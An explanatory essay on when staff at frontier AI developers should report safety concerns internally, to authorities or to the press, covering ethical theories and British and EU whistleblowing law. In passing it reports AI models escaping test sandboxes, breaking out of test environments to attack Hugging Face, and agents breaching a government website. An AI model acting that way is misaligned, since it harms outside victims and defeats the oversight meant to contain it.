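# When AI Developer Staff Should Report Concerns Internally, to Authorities or to the Public

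## What AI staff can see, and whom they can tell

Whistleblowing is a current or former insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. In the AI industry, these insiders mostly work for frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what these companies know about the dangers of their own systems stays inside the company. An employee who notices a shortened safety test, or a model that has escaped its test environment, has to decide whether to tell anyone, and whom. Since 2024, resignations, leaks, dismissals and new statutes have made that decision a matter of law and public policy as well as conscience.

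### What insiders see

The largest gap concerns models that no customer has used. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines systems that a developer uses only internally, for instance to write code or run experiments. Once a product is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors take it apart, but internal use produces no such evidence. Regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them, and some of these systems run with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Kwon and Casper note that the problem is circular, because regulators need information to oversee these systems but could compel developers to provide it only if oversight were already in place. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing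 begins.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November 2026, made it clearer how much staff can see that the public cannot. Its more than two dozen sources said the companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, sometimes impossible, to contain in internal tests. Staff were arguing over whether to release such models at all, and some wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

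Insiders also know how a safety test was run. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people who raise concerns in the industry, summarises sixteen anonymous disclosures in *Anonymous Sources*. In one, from April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing described safety evaluations that had shrunk from months to days. Testers said that in an earlier six-month testing period, some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. They also said the company had tested earlier versions of its models, not the versions it released. Readers of the published results could not have noticed this.

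Staff can also learn of security lapses before outsiders do. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to keep the release on schedule. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, among others. OpenAI says that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. It is hard to know from outside whether closer monitoring would have prevented the attack, but the employees gave their warning well before any outsider knew there was something to ask about. Even victims can learn late. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly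 investigating tens of thousands*, OpenAI took 84 days to notify an Australian government agency that OpenAI's agents had breached a website.

An internal alarm is not always evidence of a hidden scandal. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behaviour, many of them not yet public. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm. Anthropic had itself published that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox (a sealed test environment) in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not otherwise solve. Over hundreds of thousands of runs, even a rate that low would produce thousands of cases. An insider can put such a count in context in a way that an outsider who receives only the count cannot. But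 most insiders see only their own area of work, so a person who finds a flaw may not know that another team has already contained it.

Finally, insiders know how much disagreement lies behind a company's public position. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning in September 2026, a colleague wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" (The Irish Times, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). His worry was already familiar to staff. For reasons like these, the thirteen current and former AI workers who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter counted employees among the few people able to hold the companies to account.

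### The possible recipients

Staff make an internal report when they raise a concern inside the organisation, an external report when they take it to a public authority, and a public disclosure when they give information to the press or publish it for anyone to read. Reports to outside evaluators, which are independent organisations that a developer allows to examine its models or records to assess safety, fall between internal and external reports. The table lists recipients from the nearest to the most distant.

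| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Cost in confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Fix the fault or pass the concern upwards | Nothing leaves the team, but the manager usually knows who spoke |
| Compliance office or hotline | Open an inquiry, sometimes on an anonymous report | Nothing leaves the company, but more colleagues learn of it |
| Board | Overrule executives, delay a launch, replace managers | Directors from outside the company learn of it |
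| Outside evaluator | Test the technical claim and advise; cannot give orders | Technical detail reaches a few outsiders, normally under contract |
| Public authority | Demand records, investigate, bring a case | Secrets reach officials, who can keep them confidential |
| Press | Inform everyone and so create pressure; cannot compel anyone | Nobody can call the information back |

Reporting internally exposes few secrets, but it depends on people who may have caused the problem. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes a conflict of interest at OpenAI, where the whistleblowing channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many insiders who spoke to its campaigners did not know, understand or trust their employers' systems. California has tried to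 fix this by law. Section 1107.1 of its Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a large frontier developer to offer an anonymous internal channel, give the employee who reports monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The developer need not share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses.

Outside evaluators have the skill to judge a technical claim, but they work at the developer's invitation. OpenAI let two of them, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Around the start of October 2026, it then dismissed three safety employees. One of them wrote that the company had faulted him for talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied passing on any intellectual property. OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees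 question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both accounts, and no public evidence settles which is right. Either way, employees cannot assume that they may speak freely to an evaluator the company has let in. The California section also does not include evaluators or the press among its recipients, who are the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate or correct the issue.

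A public authority can both keep a secret and compel an answer, which no other recipient on the list can do. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that under American trade-secret law, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But an authority is only useful if somebody there knows what to do with the report. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, feared that there would be no clear chain of command by default and urged California to set up a secure office or hotline.

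Going to the press is the crudest option, but in most of the sixteen cases AIWI collected, it was the main way private concerns became public. A response can follow quickly. Meta revised an internal policy on how its chatbots could talk to children after a leak to Reuters. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that members of Congress were calling for oversight of the laboratories soon after the Axios story of November 2026. Anonymity only partly protects the source. AIWI also records that OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and email in order to trace a leak.

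### A breach, a danger and an opinion

Public argument about AI whistleblowers tends to run together three acts that call for different justifications.

An employee may report that the company has broken a law or one of its own rules. The recipient can then compare the company's conduct with the written law or rule. But breaking a company rule is often legal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy.

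An employee may instead report a danger that breaks no rule. The Institute for Law & AI imagines safety testers who find that a model, with a little manipulation, gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. Unless some law forbids the release, California's general whistleblower statute does not cover a tester who tells the government. Section 1107.1 now treats danger and violation as separate grounds, but the danger ground is narrow. It requires a "catastrophic risk", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. Bullock and Arnold advised strongly against protecting reports of danger only where the company has also broken its own policy. Their reasoning, which seems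 right, is that a company could then reduce its exposure to whistleblowers by writing weaker policies.

Staff can also publish opinions about risk without revealing secrets. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for twelve OpenAI model launches, left and wrote in the Atlantic that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* summarises the essay, which mainly criticises a culture of speed. Non-disparagement agreements can prevent staff from publishing such opinions by forbidding them to criticise the company, often for life. Until a public row in 2024, OpenAI made departing staff sign such an agreement or lose equity they had already earned. The agreement covered even criticism based entirely on public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop it.

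In practice, staff mix opinions with confidential facts. The employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 said, among other opinions, that training should stop, and they also described how unreleased models behave. Anyone may argue for a halt to training, but passing on the confidential facts requires a reason strong enough to override a duty of secrecy.

### The interests at stake

Public safety is the clearest reason for disclosure, but companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI observes that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring the right employee.

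Some information would also help an attacker. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that adversaries, or the models themselves, could use details of safeguards to evade them. They propose giving the public summaries and keeping the sensitive detail for trusted evaluators and regulators. Bommasani and colleagues similarly distinguish general information about a risk, which can safely be public, from a specific vulnerability, which should be reported first to those who can fix it. Much of a warning can therefore be shared without its most dangerous details.

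Colleagues also have a stake, because a claim that someone approved a model without proper checks implicates a handful of people, and the records that would clear them may be confidential too. The person who speaks risks their livelihood. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and dismissal can cost them large future payouts, as Transformer notes. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, loss of equity, blacklisting or other harm that an employer imposes because someone reported a concern.

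### Belief, recipient and public interest

A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Ethical and legal tests for this protection mostly depend on what the person believes, whom they tell and whether the disclosure is in the public interest.

The condition on belief concerns what the employee thought and on what grounds. "Good faith" is ambiguous here because it means an honest motive in older rules and often only an honest belief in newer ones. A belief is reasonable if a person with the same knowledge and training could hold it on the evidence available, even if it proves wrong. A resentful engineer with solid logs meets the reasonable-belief test but fails the older motive test, while a sincere engineer who has badly misread the logs may do the reverse. The California section requires "reasonable cause to believe" for a protected disclosure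 and a good-faith belief for the anonymous internal channel. Since the wording for that channel concerns what the employee believes, good faith there is best read as honest belief.

The guiding idea in choosing whom to tell is proportionality, meaning that staff should take a concern to the narrowest audience able to deal with it, and to a wider one only for good reason. An internal-first rule makes this a requirement by protecting or approving an outside disclosure only if the employee told the organisation first, usually with exceptions for cases such as urgent danger.

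A disclosure meets the public interest condition if the good it does outweighs the breach of confidentiality. That depends on how serious and likely the reported harm is, and on how much confidential material the employee reveals to report it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these conditions. Ethical argument can establish what a report needs to be justified, but not how often real reports meet that standard. Statutes and court rulings determine whom the law protects and where, without showing whether those protections are wise. Researchers can use formal models and experiments to trace how a rule changes the incentives for honest, mistaken and malicious reports, provided their assumptions hold. Hotline records and surveys show where employees take their concerns, though most of this data comes from outside the AI industry. Company policies show what employers promise, but *Call on AI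 Companies* reported that no major AI company published data on outcomes at the time.

AIWI's *Case Studies* covers 22 cases and finds that all six with named whistleblowers had some effect on the company, and that most of the six began with an internal report. But AIWI chose the 22 from more than 70 cases it had identified, worked from public information and did not ask the companies for their side. The collection can't show how often internal reports succeed, because it would have missed any concern that a manager quietly fixed the same week.

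## Ethical arguments about when going outside is justified

Philosophers worked out the usual conditions for going outside a company long before frontier AI developers existed, and they had engineers in mind. In 1981 Richard De George, an American philosopher of business, wrote about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. He asked when an engineer who knows of such a danger may tell the public, and when they must. Lee quotes his answer in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. An engineer may go public if the product will do serious harm and the engineer has reported the concern to superiors, then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board. Going public becomes a duty only if the engineer also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

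The conditions became less strict over time. The teaching page *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)* reproduces a version from 1990, and TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* sets out an even looser one.

| Condition | 1981 wording | Later wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | The product will do serious and considerable harm | There is a substantial threat of such harm (1990) |
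| Report to a superior | Superiors know of the concern | The employee has also concluded that the superior will do nothing effective (TU Delft) |
| Internal channels | The employee has exhausted them, up to the board | The employee has used as many as the danger, and the employee's own safety, make reasonable (TU Delft) |
| Evidence (for a duty) | Documents that would convince an impartial observer | The employee has such evidence or can get at it (TU Delft) |
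| Success (for a duty) | Strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm | A reasonable chance (1990); probable prevention at reasonable cost (TU Delft) |

Few AI employees could meet the 1981 wording, because they rarely know that a model will do harm, only that it might. The later versions can apply to employees who have this uncertainty.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, De George reasons that disclosure is permissible because preventing harm to society outweighs loyalty to the firm. Whether it is also required depends on its chance of success and on what will happen to the whistleblower, since morality does not generally demand huge personal sacrifices for other people's interests.

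Oddly, De George requires evidence only for a duty to go public, not for permission. Read literally, he allowed an engineer with no documents to go public, provided the harm was real and the company had been told about it. But the engineer cannot be sure that the harm is real. A tester who sincerely misreads a log, complains to everyone up to the board and then calls a newspaper has failed only the condition that the harm be real, which can be checked only in hindsight, and the mistake harms innocent colleagues. In the version that The Ethics Centre prints, the whistleblower must in all cases have convincing documents or access to them. That closes the gap, but it is too strict for AI staff, who may be unable to copy a file without breaking a contract. Reasonable belief is a better condition for permission. The tester needs grounds that someone with the same training could accept, even if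 no outsider could assess them, which is a separate difficulty with AI evidence.

De George also wrote only about going public. A confidential report to a regulator exposes much less, so it should need less justification.

### Dissent, disloyalty and accusation

In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility*, the moral philosopher Sissela Bok (1980) argued that whistleblowing involves dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation, and that each carries a duty. Whistleblowers who dissent claim to know better than their organisation what the public interest requires, so they have to get the facts right and ask whether the public will really benefit. Because they breach loyalty, they should look for a remedy inside the organisation and go outside only as a last resort. Because they single people out for blame, they owe those people fairness, which for Bok meant taking responsibility openly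 where possible and checking their own motives for bias.

An AI employee's disclosure may contain only some of these elements. David Robinson's essay in the Atlantic was dissent, but it mainly criticised a culture. The anonymous accounts of OpenAI's shortened safety tests contained all three. Bok's preference for open accusation is hard to apply to such sources, because employees whom the company can dismiss without giving a reason risk a great deal by signing their names. Anonymity does disadvantage the accused, who cannot question their accuser. The recipient can partly address this by learning the source's name and position, testing the claim and withholding the name from everyone else.

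Philosophers disagree about whether employees owe their firm loyalty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, John Boatright holds that they owe it some, while Ronald Duska sees only an exchange of money for labour. Duska has the stronger case about the firm itself, because a company that can dismiss a researcher tomorrow is not owed the loyalty due to a friend. But employees have also promised to keep secrets, and their colleagues rely on that promise. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks why whistleblowing might be wrong pro tanto, meaning wrong unless something weightier justifies it. The promise is a plausible reason when the facts are confidential, but it carries little weight when keeping it would hide a serious danger. It carries even less when the company obtained it under pressure, as OpenAI did from departing staff who stood to lose their equity.

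### One's own part in the wrong

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) argues that this "standard theory" does not fit what people know about actual whistleblowers. In *On complicity theory*, his critic Kline (2006) lists three alleged anomalies: burden, missing harm and failure.

*Whistle-blowing and morality* (Bouville, 2007) cites interviews by Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe in which two thirds of whistleblowers had lost their jobs or had to retire, and 84% suffered severe depression or anxiety. If people have no duty to blow the whistle when it requires a huge sacrifice, then hardly any of these whistleblowers had a duty to do so.

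There is no harm to prevent when a whistleblower reveals a wrong that no longer threatens anyone. Davis's example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had warned about the seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets months before Challenger broke apart in 1986. His testimony to the presidential commission came too late to save the crew and could only correct the record. Davis thought that if a false record counted as a "harm", the word would mean little more than "wrong".

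Failure is the usual result of whistleblowing, in Davis's view, so few whistleblowers could have had good reason to expect success.

Davis proposed that the duty comes from complicity, meaning one's own part in the wrong. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 7 Self Quiz* sets out his conditions. Employees must reveal what they know if they learned it through their work for a legitimate organisation that they voluntarily belong to, and if they believe that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak publicly. These beliefs must be justified and true. The conditions do not require that speaking out stop the wrong, because people can stop contributing to a wrong without stopping it. Complicity also makes the burden on employees less puzzling, since most people accept that avoiding one's own wrongdoing may require more sacrifice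 than helping a stranger.

Davis's complicity theory suits AI developers in one respect, because many people contribute to a single model. A researcher who improved a model's coding ability has a part in whatever the model does after an inadequately tested release. But a security engineer who comes across a falsified safety evaluation in an unrelated team contributes nothing to the wrong and still seems to have strong reason to report it. A defender of Davis could say that all staff contribute indirectly, but then complicity would no longer distinguish some staff from others.

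His account also covers only current employees, so it would exclude Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic. This is strange, because a researcher's past work remains in the model after they resign.

Kline thinks the anomalies Davis describes rest on misreadings of De George and of the cases. There is a good reply to Davis at least on missing harm, because an honest account of why one shuttle failed protects the next crew. Kline's main objection is that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers at all, given that disclosure can hurt a company's reputation, eliminate jobs and lower its share value. People want the danger stopped and care little about an employee's clean conscience. This objection seems decisive about whom the law should protect, though Davis may still be right about what some employees are obliged to do.

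### A duty of the job

Bouville argued that ethicists cannot call whistleblowing mandatory and also call whistleblowers heroes, because a hero goes beyond duty. He also accused De George of leaving the employee's own interests out of the decision, though the phrase about "reasonable cost" in the later wording partly addresses this complaint. Bouville considers speaking up a choice, and thinks people who claim a duty to their families not to lose their careers are presenting that choice as an obligation.

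The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola want whistleblowing not to require heroism. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) distinguish the view that whistleblowing is an individual's last resort from the view that it is an ordinary duty within an organisation that can correct itself. In their book *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, they argue that an individual act of dissent can be admirable but is not a duty, and they place the duty in the practices by which an organisation's members hold one another to account. In *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within*, Bocchiola and Ceva (2021) call this a "normalized resort" to whistleblowing and would leave the oversight of an institution primarily to its own members.

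An AI safety tester's job is to find faults, so reporting one should take no more courage than filing any other result, and the company is responsible for keeping a reporting channel that works. Critics fear that routine reporting would breed distrust among colleagues, but it is at least as likely to reduce it, since people who hear about faults every week have less reason to treat one report as an attack.

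The argument faces two harder problems. First, it concerns institutions whose officeholders are accountable to the public, and a private company can deny that it is one. That denial is weak from a developer whose products could injure people who never agreed to use them, but the objection does mean that the duty has to come from safety rather than from public office. Second, *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, a reply to related work by Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti, defends disclosure as a last resort and points out that members of a hierarchy have unequal power to resist a wrong. A head of safety who could block a launch but approves it bears more responsibility than the junior tester who wrote the worrying report, and the tester may have done enough by writing it.

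### Whether a bad motive matters

Bok says whistleblowers have a duty to examine their motives, which is easily confused with a duty to have good ones. Bouville quotes two ethicists who do demand good motives. One would allow whistleblowing only from "pure motives", and the other thinks any hope of a reward compromises the act. Bouville replies that we should thank someone who saves our life out of revenge or greed, not tell them never to do it again.

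Going outside can be justified even when the employee's motives are not purely moral. If an angry engineer correctly reports that a company hid a failed safety test, users are in the same danger whatever the engineer's motive. A rule requiring pure motives would leave users in that danger by silencing the engineer, and it could silence many others too. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowers appeared to have at least partly moral motives in at least 87% of its cases. The study says this result should invite scepticism, and a partly moral motive can coexist with a grudge. Requiring employees to report internally first also helps to produce resentment, since managers may have ignored the same warning for six months by the time an employee goes outside. A pure-motive rule would then penalise the employee for that resentment.

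Defenders of the motive test have a better argument, which concerns reliability. A person with a grudge, or with a job offer from a rival, has a reason to exaggerate, and an outsider often cannot check the claim. Motive is therefore a reason to examine the evidence more carefully, but not to disregard evidence that holds up. Motive can also explain why someone disclosed too much, such as a manager's private messages along with the test results, but the fault lies in what the person disclosed. Requiring an honest belief on reasonable grounds serves every purpose that the motive test was meant to serve.

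### Why the employer should hear first

Even if employees owe a company no loyalty, they have practical reasons to tell it first. The company can usually fix the fault fastest, and confidential information stays inside it. The people accused can respond before outsiders hear the accusation. Reporting internally also lets employees find out they are wrong without doing much harm. This matters more in a large company, because if hundreds of employees each decide alone whether a danger justifies a leak, the one who leaks will tend to be the one who overestimates the danger most. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and talking to informed colleagues reduces it.

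An engineering ethics board once applied the internal-first idea strictly. In the case, which Oxford University Press summarises, an engineer found that the employer was using a vendor's software in breach of an agreement and reported this on a confidential hotline. The board judged the report unethical, partly because the engineer had not given the firm a chance to fix the breach. That verdict is defensible when nobody is in danger and the firm could simply pay for the software, but it would be a poor precedent for a case involving a model that helps people make weapons.

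All these reasons depend on what the company will do with the report, so they can cease to apply. The most common argument for going outside is that reporting internally would be futile. *Whistleblowing*, from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), notes that whistleblowing assumes somebody with authority will respond, and that faith in top management is sometimes naive. But futility is easy to claim, especially for someone who never tried reporting internally. An employee who relies on this argument should be able to point to specific evidence, such as an earlier report on the same matter or an explicit refusal. When two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring, the executives' reply about the release schedule was close to a refusal. De George's original rule would still have required the employees to go to the board, whereas the later wording requires only as many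 internal steps as are reasonable given the danger.

Reporting internally first also gives a dishonest manager time to delete logs or look for the source of the report. Most managers would do neither, so an employee needs specific reasons to expect this in their own case before skipping internal channels. If they have such reasons, the employee does better to go straight to an authority that can demand the records.

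Urgency can also justify an exception to the rule. Under California's system of quarterly reports to directors, for example, a warning about next week's release could reach them after the release. But an urgent warning should go to whoever can act on it fastest, which seldom means a journalist and may mean the victim. An employee who knew that OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian government agency's website could have done the most good by making sure the agency found out immediately.

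If staff must exhaust internal channels first, those with a concern about the company's leaders have to take it to the people they are accusing. A complaint against one executive justifies bypassing that executive, but independent directors may still be fit to hear it. Staff are justified in bypassing the whole company on these grounds only if the board took part in the decision they object to or cannot overrule it.

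Each of these cases gives the employee a reason to go one step further out, but not yet to go to the press. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) proposes that AI agents that find severe wrongdoing by the people they work for should report it to internal compliance, then to an independent auditor, then to a regulator, but not on social media. This order also suits human staff, if the auditor is independent of the developer. However, staff will sometimes need to go public, because a regulator may do nothing or may have no power over a danger that breaks no law. Writing about intelligence agencies, Bellaby (2017) adds in *The ethics of whistleblowing* that sharing secrets only with overseers creates another layer of people whom nobody observes.

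The democratic argument against going to the press is stronger against civil servants than against AI developers' staff. Oxford Political Review's *Breaking Ranks* (2026) describes Boot's paradox that people want to keep the ban on leaks by officials, because such leaks violate the democratic ideal, yet some leaks deserve their support. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) calls leaking state secrets "political vigilantism" but would still allow it when the leaker acts with restraint and reveals something the public ought to know and deliberate about. No electorate chose what a frontier developer keeps secret, so the barrier to leaking should be lower for its staff. Delmas's condition fits the staff who told Axios about unreleased models that were hard to contain, since whether anyone should build such models is a matter for public deliberation. It does not cover leaking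 technical details that would help an attacker.

A strict internal-first rule can also defeat its own purpose. If reporting internally gets employees dismissed, some will skip that step and go to a reporter. *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* (2011) observes that people without legal protection may find it wiser to leak anonymously than to use official channels. Any internal-first rule needs these exceptions in some form, though European and British law handle them differently.

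### Harm that may never come

The Pinto was already on the road, but much of what worries AI staff has not happened and may never happen. Bok thought risks far in the future lacked the immediacy that makes an alarm compelling. De George's 1990 wording, a "substantial threat" of serious harm, is less strict, but it does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be to justify going outside the company.

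As a rough calculation, suppose that telling a recipient would lower the probability of a disaster by *d*, that the disaster would do harm *H*, and that the disclosure would do harm *C* through lost secrets, damage to colleagues and help to attackers. Disclosure does more good than harm if *d* × *H* is greater than *C*. A report that cuts the chance of an accident killing 10,000 people from 2% to 1% saves 100 lives on average, even though the accident probably would not have happened without the report. *C* is small for a confidential report to a regulator and much larger for a newspaper story, so the same uncertain danger can justify the report but not the story.

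*d* measures what a particular disclosure would change, and it has to rest on something specific that the employee knows. This answers the objection that the argument would justify any leak. The objection is that anyone can name a harm as large as human extinction, and then even a tiny probability seems to be enough. But a general belief that advanced AI could end humanity doesn't justify leaking a product plan, because anyone can hold that belief without knowing anything specific. *d* is even negative for some disclosures, as when publishing a gap in a safeguard makes an attack more likely.

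Bok's point about immediacy should apply to the last chance to act, which can come long before the harm. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a tester who waits until the danger is imminent may act too late.

An employee can also justify reporting without estimating the probability of harm. A company that skips a safety test it promised to run has already done something wrong, whether or not harm follows. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)* has students apply De George's conditions to Margaret Goodearl, a supervisor at Hughes Aircraft, where staff passed chips for military equipment without the required tests. She had something to report even if nobody could predict which chip would fail. Davis's focus on wrongdoing is useful here, whatever one thinks of complicity. But where a company has promised nothing and the law requires nothing, the employee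 has to argue from the danger itself.

### How often internal channels work

Telling the employer first is sensible when the employer will listen, and pointless or worse when it will not, but ethical argument cannot establish how often employers listen. If managers fix nine dangers in ten soon after hearing of them, a rule that staff report internally first does little harm and prevents many needless leaks. If they fix one in ten, the same rule mostly delays action and lets the company know whom to watch. De George, Bok and their critics could accept both statements and still disagree about the rule, because they have different employers in mind.

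Whistleblowers' own expectations don't show how often managers act on concerns raised internally. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* has enough information in only 17 of its cases to tell whether the person had doubted that anyone would act, and in 12 of those the person had. They may have been right, but this collection, like AIWI's, leaves out the concerns that managers quietly fixed. The rate surely also varies with the concern. Fixing a broken log takes a developer an afternoon, while delaying a launch may mean losing its lead over a rival, so an average over both would be little help in predicting whether it would delay the launch.

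## European and British law on the order of recipients

British law sets no fixed order of recipients. A worker may go straight to a regulator, and sometimes to a newspaper, but must meet more conditions the wider the audience. Parliament created this system with the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. Brightmine's *The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* quotes Lord Borrie's speech introducing the bill in the House of Lords, in which he promised that the law would stand by workers "provided they raise the matter in a responsible and reasonable way". European Union law also lets staff go straight to an authority, and since August 2026 it has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act.

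### The British Act step by step

To be protected, a worker must first have made a "qualifying disclosure". *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (1998), the part of employment law that the Act created, defines this as a disclosure of information that the worker reasonably believes serves the public interest and tends to show a wrong on a statutory list. The list includes crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, environmental damage, danger to anyone's health or safety, and deliberate concealment of any of these. The wrong may be past, present or likely in the future, and may happen outside Britain.

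Danger to health or safety is the most useful item for AI staff because it does not require a breach of law. California's general whistleblower statute would not cover the testers in the Institute for Law & AI's biological-weapons example, but they could make a qualifying disclosure under British law. The Act refers to people whose safety "is likely to be endangered" but does not specify how probable the harm must be. A family living below a dam with a 2% chance of failing, for example, is in danger even though the dam will probably hold. On that reading, even a small chance of catastrophe could count, though a tribunal might dismiss a very remote one as speculation.

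What else the worker must show depends on who receives the information.

| Recipient | What the worker must reasonably believe | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed wrong | None |
| Prescribed regulator | The same, and also that the matter is within the regulator's remit and the information is substantially true | None |
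| Anyone else, including the press | The disclosure is in the public interest, tends to show a listed wrong and is substantially true | No personal gain; one of three preconditions; disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances |
| Anyone else, for an exceptionally serious failure | The same as for the press | No personal gain; the failure really is exceptionally serious; disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances |

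An internal report requires the least evidence. The worker can pass on information that points to a problem without believing that every allegation in it is substantially true. A report to someone outside the company counts as a report to the employer if it follows a procedure the employer has authorised. A developer could therefore name an outside evaluator in its reporting policy, and staff could report to the evaluator under the same conditions as to their manager. This would place little burden on the company and remove much of the uncertainty about what staff may tell evaluators.

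A "prescribed" regulator is one that the government has listed for a particular subject. The worker doesn't have to tell the employer first, but must reasonably believe that the concern falls within the regulator's remit. A leak of personal data clearly belongs with the data-protection regulator, but it is less clear which regulator covers a model that is good at designing weapons.

To report to anyone else, the worker must meet one of three preconditions. The first is that the worker reasonably expects the employer to retaliate for a report to the employer or the regulator. The second is that there is no prescribed regulator and the worker reasonably expects someone to hide or destroy the evidence if the employer hears of the concern. The third is that the worker has already told the employer or a regulator substantially the same thing. If there is a prescribed regulator, fear for the evidence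 does not by itself allow the worker to go to the press.

A disclosure that meets a precondition must also be reasonable in the tribunal's judgment. The tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the failure was and whether it was continuing. It also considers any duty of confidentiality the employer owed to other people, what the first recipient did or could have done, and whether the worker followed the company's procedure. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had worked in London, their email would have met a precondition for disclosing outside the company. A tribunal could still have found it reasonable for them to tell a security agency but unreasonable to tell a reporter.

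The route for exceptionally serious failures drops the preconditions. It is risky because the failure must actually be exceptionally serious, and a worker's reasonable belief that it is does not suffice. The government's guidance, *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, notes that the law does not define the phrase and that tribunals interpret it case by case. An employee would therefore learn the tribunal's view only after losing the job. Releasing a model that makes a pandemic easier to start seems a strong candidate, while cutting a safety test from months to days seems a weaker one.

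The Act also voids any agreement with the employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. An exit contract like OpenAI's old one could not have stopped a British worker from disclosing evidence of a danger, though it might still have barred an essay containing only opinions. The Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, which could matter to staff who handle official secrets while testing models with a government.

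### Good faith and the public interest

The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* originally protected workers only if they made the disclosure "in good faith". In 2004 the Court of Appeal, in Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre, took this to mean an honest motive, so a worker who sincerely believed an allegation could lose protection for making it mainly out of spite. Parliament removed the good-faith condition with effect from 25 June 2013 (*Employment Rights Act 1996*, notes). Bad faith can now only reduce the worker's compensation, by up to 25%.

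The change protects an engineer who reports out of resentment but has solid logs, and who would have been at risk under the old rule. The remaining reduction in the award is hard to justify, because by the time a tribunal considers it, the worker has already shown a reasonable belief. But a smaller award deters far fewer people than no protection at all. The ban on personal gain still applies to disclosures to the press and other wider audiences, so a worker who sells the story to a newspaper loses protection. A statutory reward does not count as personal gain.

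In the same reform, Parliament added the public-interest test because workers had been using the Act to pursue breaches of their own employment contracts. The Court of Appeal explained the test in 2017 in Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed. Mohamed Nurmohamed, a director at a London estate agent, alleged that the firm had misstated its accounts by £2 million to £3 million, reducing the commission of about a hundred senior managers, including himself. His main concern was his own income, but he still won. The judges held that a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, but that the public interest need not be the worker's reason for making it. A tribunal can find the belief reasonable on grounds that the worker did not think of at the time.

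The judges said that where the worker also has a private stake, tribunals should consider how many people the wrong affects, how badly, whether it was deliberate and who committed it. These factors help with disputes that mix pay and safety. A company's threat to one departing researcher's shares over a missed deadline is a private quarrel. But if the company makes every departing researcher choose between their shares and their freedom to criticise its safety record, a complaint about that policy could serve the public interest even if the person making it mostly wants the shares.

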